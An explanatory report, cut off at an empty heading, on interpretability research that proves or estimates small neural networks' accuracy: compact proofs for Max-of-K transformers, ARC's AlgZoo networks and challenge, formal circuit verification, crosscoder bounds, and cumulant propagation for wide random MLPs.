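Researchers have already explained a few small networks well enough to prove things about them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained transformers to pick the largest number in a list, worked out how the networks do it, and used what they learned to construct compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. ARC funded the project. People found these explanations by hand, so the experiments test what a checker can do with a good explanation, not whether software could find one.

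In the Max-of-K task, a network reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Most of the work used K = 4, which allows 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. The network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head (the part that moves information between positions) and no MLP. With K = 4, it has 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the copies get 99.92% of all inputs right. The team also trained 604 networks with K = 5, 10 and 20.

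### From weights to a guaranteed bound

Each proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Someone has to check the argument only once, and then the program can run on any network of the same design. Running the program accounts for nearly all of a proof's length, so the team measured length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

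The computer does only part of the checking. Jason Gross, who led the work, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the team had written the general arguments with pen and paper, though a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof) could check them (*Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*). The arguments also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the team left accounting for rounding to later work.

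Ayonrinde and Jaburi write the checker as V(θ, *E*), where θ stands for the weights and *E* for the explanation. In the Max-of-K proofs, the explanation determines which inputs the program groups together and which parts of the network it replaces with something simpler. The program assumes the worst possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation cannot lead to a false bound. If the explanation treats an important part of the network as unimportant, the worst case for that part is very bad, and the bound drops. A heuristic estimate lacks this protection because one-sided arguments can push it in either direction.

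Two ways of proving a bound on a network's accuracy need no explanation of how the network works. One does no computation and proves that the accuracy is at least 0%. The other, brute force, runs the network on every input and finds the exact accuracy. Running the network on only half the inputs proves that the accuracy is at least about 50%, if it gets them all right. An explanation is useful to the checker if it gives a better bound than these methods for the same amount of computation.

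### Three proofs for the same networks

To solve the task, the network's attention head at the last position takes a weighted average of information from all positions, with much more weight on larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a 50 gets roughly 40 times as much weight as a 47. The network then outputs the number that dominates the average. This step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one list in 8,000 contains only numbers that small.

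The team wrote 102 proof strategies, which use different amounts of this explanation. These three show the range for K = 4:

| Proof | What it uses about the network | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The answer comes from attending to one number | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the list | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

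Brute force takes about a minute for K = 4, but each additional number in the list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. For K = 20, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

The cubic proof avoids this growth because attention produces an average, and an average is never more extreme than the most extreme value in it. In the list 50, 12, 7, 30, the largest number is 50, and the last number, 30, affects how the head distributes its attention. The 12 and the 7 can only pull the average away from the right answer. If the network is right when both of them are 12s, when both are 7s, and in a few similar cases, it must also be right when there is one of each. The program therefore checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ (262,144) such combinations for any list length,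 and for each one the program tries different numbers of copies and assumes the worst order.

Gross told Filan that this step needs only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. That was enough to prove an average accuracy of 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20, each in under two minutes. The K = 20 result is the most impressive, because nobody could test all 64²⁰ inputs.

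The sub-cubic proofs use too little computation to check every combination of three numbers. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, the program can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that the network copies whichever of them would give the worst result. If another number in the list is too close to the largest, the program stops and counts the list as a mistake.

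Knowing which quantities vary together can improve a bound without extra computation. Suppose that the network's margin of success is the sum of two parts, and both depend on the same number *y*:

- When *y* = 1, the first part is 10 and the second is about −10.
- When *y* = 2, both are about 0.
- The second part also varies by up to 0.1 for other reasons.

A program that finds the worst case of each part separately gets 0 and −10.1, for a total of −10.1. This total can never occur, because the two worst cases need different values of *y*. If the program first moves the average of the second part into the first, the first part becomes 0 for both values of *y* and only the variation of 0.1 remains, so the worst case is −0.1. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

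All these bounds cover every possible input list, treating each as equally likely. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than sampling gives, but the bounds are still much too loose for a developer worried about rare catastrophes. The cubic proof for K = 4 allows a failure rate of up to 4.69%, nearly 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. Because the program handles groups of inputs separately, it could give more weight to dangerous inputs, or even try to prove that no failure exists. Gross expects this to be easy to set up but warns that the bounds might be much worse.

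### Whether a short proof is a sign of understanding

Gross originally wanted proofs for their own sake, but came to see them mainly as a way to measure how good an explanation is. He thinks reasonably short proofs require understanding. He also hopes proofs could give a powerful search program a target it cannot game. For example, when one language model labels the neurons of another, it is hard to know how much to trust the labels. If the model produced a proof instead, anyone could grade its explanation by the proof's length and the tightness of the bound.

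To test whether shorter proofs go with more understanding, Gross and colleagues counted the values that each proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't account for them. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 outputs for each of 16.8 million inputs, which is about a billion values. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave roughly 4,000 to 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore leave less unexplained, but the measure partly guarantees this result, since a program with more values to look up has more work to do.

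The parts of the proof that the team could not shorten are better evidence. A 64 × 64 table describes how much attention each number gets for each possible last number. Its strongest pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a proof can use that pattern instead of the table. A second table describes the copying. The team did not understand how the network copies 64 different numbers using only 32 internal dimensions, and found no way to bound this table without computing all of it.

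The proofs also provided some understanding of the model. One proof strategy replaced the last number's direct effect on the output with its average over all 64 possible values, and the bound hardly changed, which showed that the direct effect is much the same whatever the last number is. But the team acknowledges that none of its proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

The researchers also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. They used proofs that replace the attention table with its strongest pattern, applying each one to all 151 networks. The more completely that pattern dominated a network's table, the higher the bound tended to be. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. In the other versions of the task, it accounted for between 22% and 42%. These proofs are equally long, so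 extra computation cannot explain the differences in the bounds.

Across all 102 strategies, however, those that use more understanding tend to prove weaker bounds. They use that understanding to simplify the network, and each simplification loses some detail. A weak bound alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation is bad. A fair comparison needs proofs of similar length.

### Small errors that add up

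The main obstacle to shorter proofs was what the team calls structureless noise, small leftover values in the network that seem to do nothing. Proving that they do nothing can take a lot of computation.

For example, suppose that two 100 × 100 tables contain numbers of size 0.1 with random signs. Each entry in their product is the sum of 100 terms of size 0.01. Most of these cancel out, and the result is typically about 0.1. But a checker that knows only the sizes has to allow for all 100 terms having the same sign, which would give 1. Multiplying by more tables of the same kind makes the gap much larger:

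| Tables multiplied | Typical entry | Worst case from sizes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 |

In the Max-of-K networks, attention also depends on a product of four matrices. The team removed the main patterns from each matrix, leaving small remainders that looked random. The team's conference slides, also titled *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), compare several bounds on how much these remainders could matter. Multiplying everything out gives the exact figure, about 1.8, while three approximations give 2.0, 5.7 and 97. A proof can't guarantee any useful accuracy when its error bound is far above the true error.

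For a network this small, the program can multiply out the tables. Gross thinks this would be feasible even in a large network if there were nothing between the tables. But large networks have nonlinear functions between them, and a proof would have to cover all the ways these functions could interact, which could take as much computation as running the network on every input.

ARC sees these results as an illustration of why proofs are unworkable for large networks, since the best provable bound gets looser as the proof gets shorter. Understanding the network better doesn't remove the problem, because whatever remains unexplained may have no structure to understand.

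Gross is less pessimistic and told Filan that he had not found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. He was advising projects that try to remove useless noise by training the network a little more. This wouldn't work for values that are noise in one calculation but essential in another. For those, he suggests rearranging the network so that the values cancel systematically instead of by chance. For example, random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, but confirming this for 10,000 directions means checking about 50 million pairs. If the directions followed a rule, a short argument might cover every pair. Both remedies change the network itself, so they would help only developers who are willing to change theirs.

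### A heuristic estimate for the same task

ARC's approach estimates the effect of the leftovers instead of assuming the worst case. While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu tried this on a Max-of-10 network of the same design (*max of k Heuristic Estimator*, 2024). His program estimates the average probability that the network gives to the right answer.

For each possible largest number, the program estimates how much attention that number and the others will get, then how strongly the network will favour each possible output. It divides the possible values of each uncertain quantity into ten equally likely groups, from lowest to highest, and stores the average of each group. To combine two quantities, it assumes that they are independent, calculates all 100 combinations, sorts them, and averages them in groups of ten. The estimate takes about three seconds.

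Wu's program estimated 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990, a difference of 0.002 percentage points. The cubic proof for K = 10 guarantees an average accuracy of 91.4% for networks whose true accuracy averages 99.88%, a gap of about 8.5 points. The comparison is rough because Wu used a single network and lists without repeated numbers, and measured the probability of the right answer instead of how often the network's top choice is right.

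The match is also less impressive than it looks, because the network is almost perfect and a guess of 1 would have been off by just 0.01 points. Wu made the test harder by adding random noise to every weight, producing 100 damaged networks with a range of accuracies. The estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 points too high on average. That is still much closer than the proofs came on undamaged networks. For safety, though, it is the wrong direction, because an estimate that is too high understates how often a network fails, which a lower bound can never do.

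Wu found the true values for the damaged networks by sampling 10,000 lists for each, so the experiment doesn't show that his method beats sampling. He also strongly suspected that his explanation would fail ARC's test of surprise accounting, because it uses more apparent coincidences than the training of such a small network could account for. The explanation also works only for averages, and Wu had no version for specific inputs, which mechanistic anomaly detection would need.

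### Testing published interpretations

Proofs can reveal gaps in explanations that people had found convincing. For example, two teams of interpretability researchers explained the same model, which had learned the operation of a mathematical group, such as combining two shuffles of a deck of cards into one. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, both explanations seemed valid but described inconsistent mechanisms, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them.

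Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Gross, took up this conflict in 2024 and turned explanations of such networks into compact proofs. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which builds on the method, they found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof, so the less detailed explanations had left out structure that a checker could use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the method accounts for many of the qualities of a good explanation, including accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi has also worked on the method.

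Another follow-up concerns modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Gross and colleagues chose it as the next task because the transformers that learn it include an MLP with ReLUs, which the Max-of-K networks lack. Gross says these nonlinear parts seem to be the hardest to compress. The team's slides give integration as the way to compress them. When many neurons each contribute a little to an output, their sum is close to the area under a curve, so the checker could use a formula for that area instead of going through the neurons one by one.

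### Explanations found by software

In all this work, people had to construct a proof by hand for each type of network and task. Two papers from 2026 describe ways to automate more of the process.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Their program starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. After each removal, an existing verification tool checks whether the remaining circuit still gives nearly the same output as the full network. The researchers join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, so that the tool can try to prove a limit on the difference between the two outputs. The program keeps the component if the tool can't prove this limit.

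The proof covers every input in a small region around each of the chosen images, including all the slight changes to pixels that nobody has tried. The usual method instead tests the circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues compared the two on standard image networks from research on verification, using 100 batches of images for each dataset:

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average circuit size, sampled | Average circuit size, proved | Average time for the proved circuit |
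|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold throughout the region, as the method ensures. The sampled circuits often fail, even though they are only slightly smaller and had passed their tests. Sampling took less than a second in every case, and the guarantee requires thousands of times as much computation.

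The guarantee for Max-of-K covers all possible inputs, but this one applies only near the chosen images. It shows that the circuit agrees with the network, which may itself be wrong. Hadad and colleagues say that verification tools are still too limited for state-of-the-art models.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes an attempt to extend this approach to language models. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activations in all of a model's layers with one list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Software learns the features, so a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof would remove the need to write a new proof for each model. The method uses the crosscoder's description as the explanation and bounds how far the real model could depart from it.

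The bound grows from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error from this layer

Here *K* is the most the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If *K* were 3 in every layer, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 0.81 after four layers, even without any new errors. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron at the same time, because the proof assumes that one feature dominates each neuron and treats the rest as error.

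The researchers tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's total input from all features. They then trained the crosscoder with a penalty for overlap between features at the same neuron, which raised the share to 80% but made the crosscoder's description of the activations about 20% less accurate. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one MLP layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovers, compared with 10% without a penalty. This training adapts the explanation to the checker, whether or not it also makes the features easier for people to understand.

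The errors were still too large for a useful bound on the whole model, and the method gave an informative bound only within a single MLP layer. The trade-off between overlap and accuracy looked similar in other language models of very different sizes. The cubic proof did give useful bounds on whole Max-of-K networks, but the largest of these had only around 10,000 weights.

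## Case studies of networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Researchers proved useful bounds on the accuracy of the Max-of-K networks, which have thousands of parameters. A stricter test is to estimate a network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and researchers can fail it even on much smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which Hilton published in January 2026, is a collection of such networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC offers them as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand neural networks completely. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

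ARC thinks interpretability researchers have spent too little time fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partially understanding enormously complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks that AlgZoo's small networks are trained on, so ARC regards understanding those networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

ARC treats an explanation of a network's performance as a mechanistic estimate of that performance. For a network that has to choose between ten positions, 10% is a very crude mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. ARC compares its estimates with sampling. It also uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network, a standard it generally considers harder to meet than matching sampling. It claims full understanding only if the total surprise is no greater than the optimisation that went into the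 network.

### Finding the second-largest number

AlgZoo has four families of networks, one for each task. ARC has spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 7, the right answer is the third position. The network reads one number at a time and updates its hidden state, which consists of one activation per neuron, all starting at 0:

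new state = ReLU(*A* × old state + *B* × next number)

After the last number, a third table of weights, *C*, turns the state into one score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. A network with *d* neurons and *n* input numbers has *d*² weights in *A*, *d* in *B* and *nd* in *C*. The input numbers come independently from a bell curve centred on 0.

ARC studied three of these networks closely, and each time used what it learned to build a better network by hand:

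| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of the hand-built network | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About as efficient |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) | No adequate estimate |

### Ten parameters and six linear pieces

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The hand-built network finds it with two neurons, whose activations we can call *a* and *b*. When the next number *x* arrives, they become

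new *a* = ReLU(−*a* + *b* + *x*)
new *b* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − *x*)

The score for the first position is *a* − *b*, and the score for the second is *b* − *a*. If the numbers are 3 and 5, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0 after the first number, and *a* is 2 and *b* is 0 after the second. The scores are then 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. For any two numbers, the final value of *a* − *b* is the second number minus the first, so the network always picks the correct position.

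Training produced a network with the same pattern of signs but slightly different weights. To analyse it, ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the weights in *B* became +1 and −1, which doesn't change any output. It then subtracted the score for the first position from the score for the second. The difference should be negative whenever the second number is larger.

A ReLU is linear except at 0, where it switches on or off. If we plot the first number *x*₁ against the second number *x*₂, the switches divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the scores has the form

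*p* × *x*₁ − *q* × *x*₂

where *p* and *q* are positive and depend on the wedge. In two wedges *p* is smaller than *q*, and in two others it is larger. The network never makes a mistake in these four. In one of them, for example, both numbers are positive and the second is larger, so having *p* smaller than *q* guarantees that the difference is negative.

Mistakes can happen only in the other two wedges, which contain the line where the two numbers are equal. There, *p* and *q* match to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network should change its answer exactly on that line, but the mismatch tilts the boundary by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge. The tilts add up to 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of numbers from the bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about

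1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision. ARC could have made its estimate almost exact by computing *p* and *q* more precisely.

The total surprise is about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 bits |
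| Whether each of the four weights in *A* is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 bits |
| Which of *p* and *q* is larger in each of the four safe wedges | 4 bits |
| That *p* and *q* match to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two | 22 bits |

Rescaling the neurons adds no surprise, because it works for any weights. Almost no surprise remains after the explanation, since the calculation is essentially exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make *p* and *q* nearly equal in both wedges. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming to understand the network fully.

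The method amounts to checking every piece, so it would not count as understanding in a network that applied its neurons many more times. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, and each piece adds at least one bit of surprise. The amount of optimisation can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is 13,824 for 432 weights at 32 bits each. An explanation that checked more than about 14,000 pieces one by one would have more surprise than this limit allows.

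### Approximate symmetries in the 32-parameter network

ARC considered the 32-parameter network already too deep for an explanation that checks every piece separately, so it looked for symmetries that would let one check cover several pieces. In the hand-built two-neuron network, for example, changing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of *a* and *b*, and so swaps the two scores. Checking the three wedges where the first number is positive therefore also shows what happens in the other three.

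In a trained network, such symmetries hold only approximately. Relying on one reduces the computation and the surprise of the explanation, but introduces an error wherever the symmetry is inexact. Hilton's notes on the network give two estimates of its accuracy, which use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation.

ARC found that it could roughly match the efficiency of sampling on this network, which meets the standard of the matching sampling principle. This is a much weaker result than for the 10-parameter network, where the estimate took far less compute than sampling. ARC says that it "more-or-less" has a full understanding, but that this is less clear than for the smaller network. To be certain, it would need to count how much optimisation went into the network, which is hard to do for any trained network.

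### Features of the 432-parameter network

With 16 neurons and ten steps, checking pieces is no longer feasible even with the help of symmetries. ARC instead looked for features, meaning recognisable quantities that neurons keep track of. It found five neurons that depend almost entirely on one another and the latest input. The right-hand column shows what they would hold after reading 2, 5, 3, 1 if the pattern were exact:

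| Neuron | What it approximately holds | Value after 2, 5, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that, if at all | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 4 |
| 6 | The largest number with the second-to-last left out, minus the latest | 4 |
| 1 | The largest number with the third-to-last left out, minus the latest | 2 |

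(All of these treat 0 as if it were also in the list.)

ARC derived these descriptions from the weights. The values of neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far. At the next step, neuron 2 is set to this sum, and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(next number − sum), which is positive only if the next number is larger than the sum. The other three neurons combine the values of neurons 2 and 4 and subtract the latest number.

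Neurons 1 and 6 hold what ARC calls leave-one-out maxima. Leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and then the new maximum is the second-largest. In the example, neuron 1 leaves out the 5 and has a value of 2. Adding the latest number, 1, gives 3, the second-largest number in the list. Neuron 6 leaves out the 3, so the maximum stays at 5.

ARC's hand-built network computes all ten leave-one-out maxima, one for each position, and uses them to find the right answer 99% of the time, so these features are enough to do the task well. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't work the same way.

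### Why the features do not give an accuracy

Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built network. Its descriptions of the first five are approximations. ARC did not work out how large the errors are, but they are more significant for the more complicated neurons.

These errors matter because the trained network gives the wrong answer on 4.7% of lists. Someone who knows only that it tracks leave-one-out maxima can see how it might get the answer right, but can't tell how often it fails. To work that out, they would need to know how far each neuron departs from its ideal value, how these departures combine over ten steps, and how often the result changes which score is highest.

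Sampling is also hard to outperform. Running this network once takes about 3,000 multiplications. A hundred runs typically give its accuracy to within about 2 percentage points, and 10,000 runs to within about 0.2. A mechanistic estimate has to be at least that accurate with the same number of operations, including those needed to account for 11 tangled neurons.

ARC expects that a good estimate for the 432-parameter network would have to combine features with the methods it used on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to produce most of it. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on this network. It describes its analysis as fairly traditional interpretability and a warm-up for the algorithms it wants.

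### The open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy with no more squared error than sampling, for any given amount of computation. Testing a method on this network alone would not be enough, because the method's estimate could be close by luck. Even a program that always printed 95.3% would pass.

The test therefore adds enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averages the method's squared error over many noisy copies. A method that always prints 95.3% would then fail, because the copies have different accuracies. ARC prefers a test that takes more work, which averages over networks trained from different random seeds, and AlgZoo includes five more networks of the same size for it. This test is also closer to what a developer needs, because random noise damages a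 network's structure, while training from a new seed may produce a different structure that the method has to handle.

Two readers of ARC's post made substantial progress on describing the network. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and found that the signal each receives from the previous step is approximately

*a*(δ) × *M* + *b*(δ) × max(*S*, 0)

Here *M* is the largest number so far, *S* is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest number arrived. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in these signals, though only about 95% in some subsets. The reader acknowledged that the formula was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. It did not cover ten of the other neurons or show how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, and the reader only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern.

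The second reader, Martin Keane, found that the hidden state follows a spiral, turning a little at each step. The angle shows how long ago a number arrived, and the output weights convert that angle into a position. A second pattern, about a quarter as large, helps the network distinguish the largest number from the second-largest.

Another participant asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights. A formula fitted to observed activations does not count as mechanistic. Even an excellent fit does not determine the accuracy, because a small error can change the answer when two scores are close.

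Keane then used a more deductive method. He worked out which ReLUs are on at each step, which makes every step linear, and multiplied the steps together into a single table for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. But this calculation includes only those two numbers. Keane had already found that the network is right 100% of the time when the other eight are set to 0, so its mistakes must come from those eight. Because the calculation ignores them, it implies an accuracy of 100%, which is 4.7 points too high, and sampling does about as well with 20 runs.

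As of early December 2026, no researcher or AI agent appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. This is only weak evidence that the problem is very hard, since few people have reported serious attempts. ARC launched a contest in 2026 with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it uses networks with random weights rather than trained ones. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal but "remarkably hard".

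## Experiments on networks with random weights

ARC has had its clearest success on untrained networks. In May 2026 its researchers published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which describes a mechanistic method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights. If the network is wide enough relative to its depth, the method is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. One ARC researcher counts it among the "crown jewels" of the organisation's approach.

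Every layer of these networks has the same number of neurons, *n*, called the width. The weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*, which is a standard way to initialize a ReLU network before training. The inputs are also normally distributed. The method takes the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output over all inputs. Most theory about wide random networks instead fixes an input and averages over possible weights, so it describes networks in general rather than the one a developer has.

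### Following a distribution through the network

Sampling sends individual inputs through the network. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, sends through an approximate description of all the inputs at once. The description consists of cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means. Second-order cumulants are covariances, which measure how two quantities vary together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. For two quantities,

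E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*)

so the covariance is exactly what the presumption of independence leaves out. A third-order cumulant is the part of E[*XYZ*] that means and covariances do not account for, and higher orders continue the pattern. In a bell-curve distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The program tracks cumulants up to some maximum order *K*. With *K* = 1 the method is called mean propagation, and with *K* = 2 covariance propagation.

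A network with two inputs shows how covariance propagation works. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the first layer compute

*z*₁ = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂
*z*₂ = *x*₁

1. The program starts with the weighted sums. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 (for *z*₁, 0.36 + 0.64), and their covariance is 0.6, because they share *x*₁. This step is exact.
2. Next comes the ReLU. When a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 passes through a ReLU, the output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. For the covariance, the program multiplies 0.6 by the average slope of each ReLU. Each is on for half of the inputs, so the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. This is the first term of an infinite series, and the exact covariance is 0.180.
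3. Suppose that a neuron in the second layer computes twice the first activation minus the second. Its sum has mean 2 × 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.399 and variance 4 × 0.341 + 0.341 − 4 × 0.15 = 1.10.
4. The program treats this sum as a bell curve with that mean and variance, and calculates that the average output of the neuron's ReLU is 0.65.

The true average is 0.52. Most of the error comes from the last step, because the sum's distribution is far from a bell curve. For 35% of inputs, both first-layer neurons are off and the sum is exactly 0. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, each sum combines hundreds of activations and is much closer to a bell curve. Cumulants of the third order and above can correct for much of the remaining difference. Covariances between different neurons are also much smaller in a wide network, typically around 1/√*n*, or 0.06 at width 256. With a covariance of that size,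 the shortcut in the second step would be off by only about 2%.

### What the 2026 version added

The outline of this algorithm dates from ARC's 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton says that the team did not find the details that make the algorithm accurate until after adopting the goal of outperforming sampling.

The 2026 version also tracks averages of powers of each activation, such as its square, and derives the neuron's variance from them. ARC calls these averages power cumulants. They are needed because the shortcut for covariances is inaccurate for variances. The shortcut relies on the covariance being small, which makes the later terms of the series tiny because they contain higher powers of it. In the example, the neuron's variance is 1, so the shortcut would give a variance after the ReLU of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5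 = 0.25 instead of 0.341. This is 27% too low, and making the network wider does not reduce the error.

When *K* is odd, the program also keeps one number from the next order up, called the full trace. For mean propagation, this is the sum of all the variances in a layer. Without it, the program would have no measure of how widely the activations spread, which affects the average output of a ReLU. If the input has mean 0, a variance of 1 gives an average output of 0.399, and a variance of 4 gives 0.798.

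ARC tested how much these two changes mattered by removing them. Without them, the error did not shrink as the networks got wider, and the method could not compete with sampling.

The third addition saves computation without changing the answer. The third-order cumulants of 256 neurons form a table with 256³ entries, or about 16.8 million. For *K* = 3 and above, the program can factorise this table into a combination of smaller tables and keep it in that form from layer to layer. This reduces storage and computation by a factor of about *n*, ignoring constants. In theory, this saving lets the program outperform sampling instead of only matching it.

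### Two theorems

To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling needs 1/ε² runs, and each run takes about *n*² operations per layer. Its total time is therefore proportional to *n*²/ε². ARC's researchers proved two results about their own method:

- The basic version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to *n*²/ε², the same as sampling.
- The factorised version needs time proportional to only *n*/ε², provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*² when the network gets wider.

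Both theorems assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows, that ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/*n*, and that the activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the researchers believe they could extend the proofs to it with more work. The error is an average over random choices of weights, so the method may do badly on an individual network. The theorems also don't specify the constants, so we can't tell from them how wide a network has to be before the method has an advantage.

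The program sets *K* according to the tolerance. Its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ, so with *K* = 3, doubling the width *n* should cut the error to about an eighth. ARC conjectures that the error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, and its measurements roughly agree. With *K* = 3, doubling the depth would make the error about eight times larger, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth.

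### Results at width 256

ARC tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using five random seeds. It treated the averages over about 17 billion sampled inputs as the true values. With 4 hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the operations.

The advantage depended heavily on depth. With 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions were around 1,000 times better than sampling, and with 4 they were 10 to 100 times better. With 8, they fell behind sampling once *K* reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a stronger form of sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10. Two other activation functions gave similar results to ReLU.

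These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has made no serious effort to optimise the code. Some steps that account for few of the operations take most of the time. The count also leaves out repeated operations that ARC's code performs but a better program could avoid. ARC expects more programming work to solve this problem.

Narrow networks are a more basic problem. Their sums are distributed less like bell curves, as in the two-input example, and tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. ARC does not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

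### Rare events

The experiment most relevant to safety concerns probabilities. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became the probability that this input exceeds 3. With *K* = 3, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs.

With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, the mechanistic estimates had a typical error of less than 30% of the probability. The mechanistic method remained more accurate than sampling and three other methods until the probability fell close to 1 in 57 million.

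This matters because an estimate of zero would satisfy the matching sampling principle, taken literally, for events this rare. Here the method did much better than the principle requires. But the event was just a single neuron exceeding a threshold in an untrained network. A catastrophe detector would pick out a far more complicated event, whose rare cases might depend on a particular mechanism in the trained network, such as a backdoor, that no one would expect to find in random weights.

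### Training on an estimate

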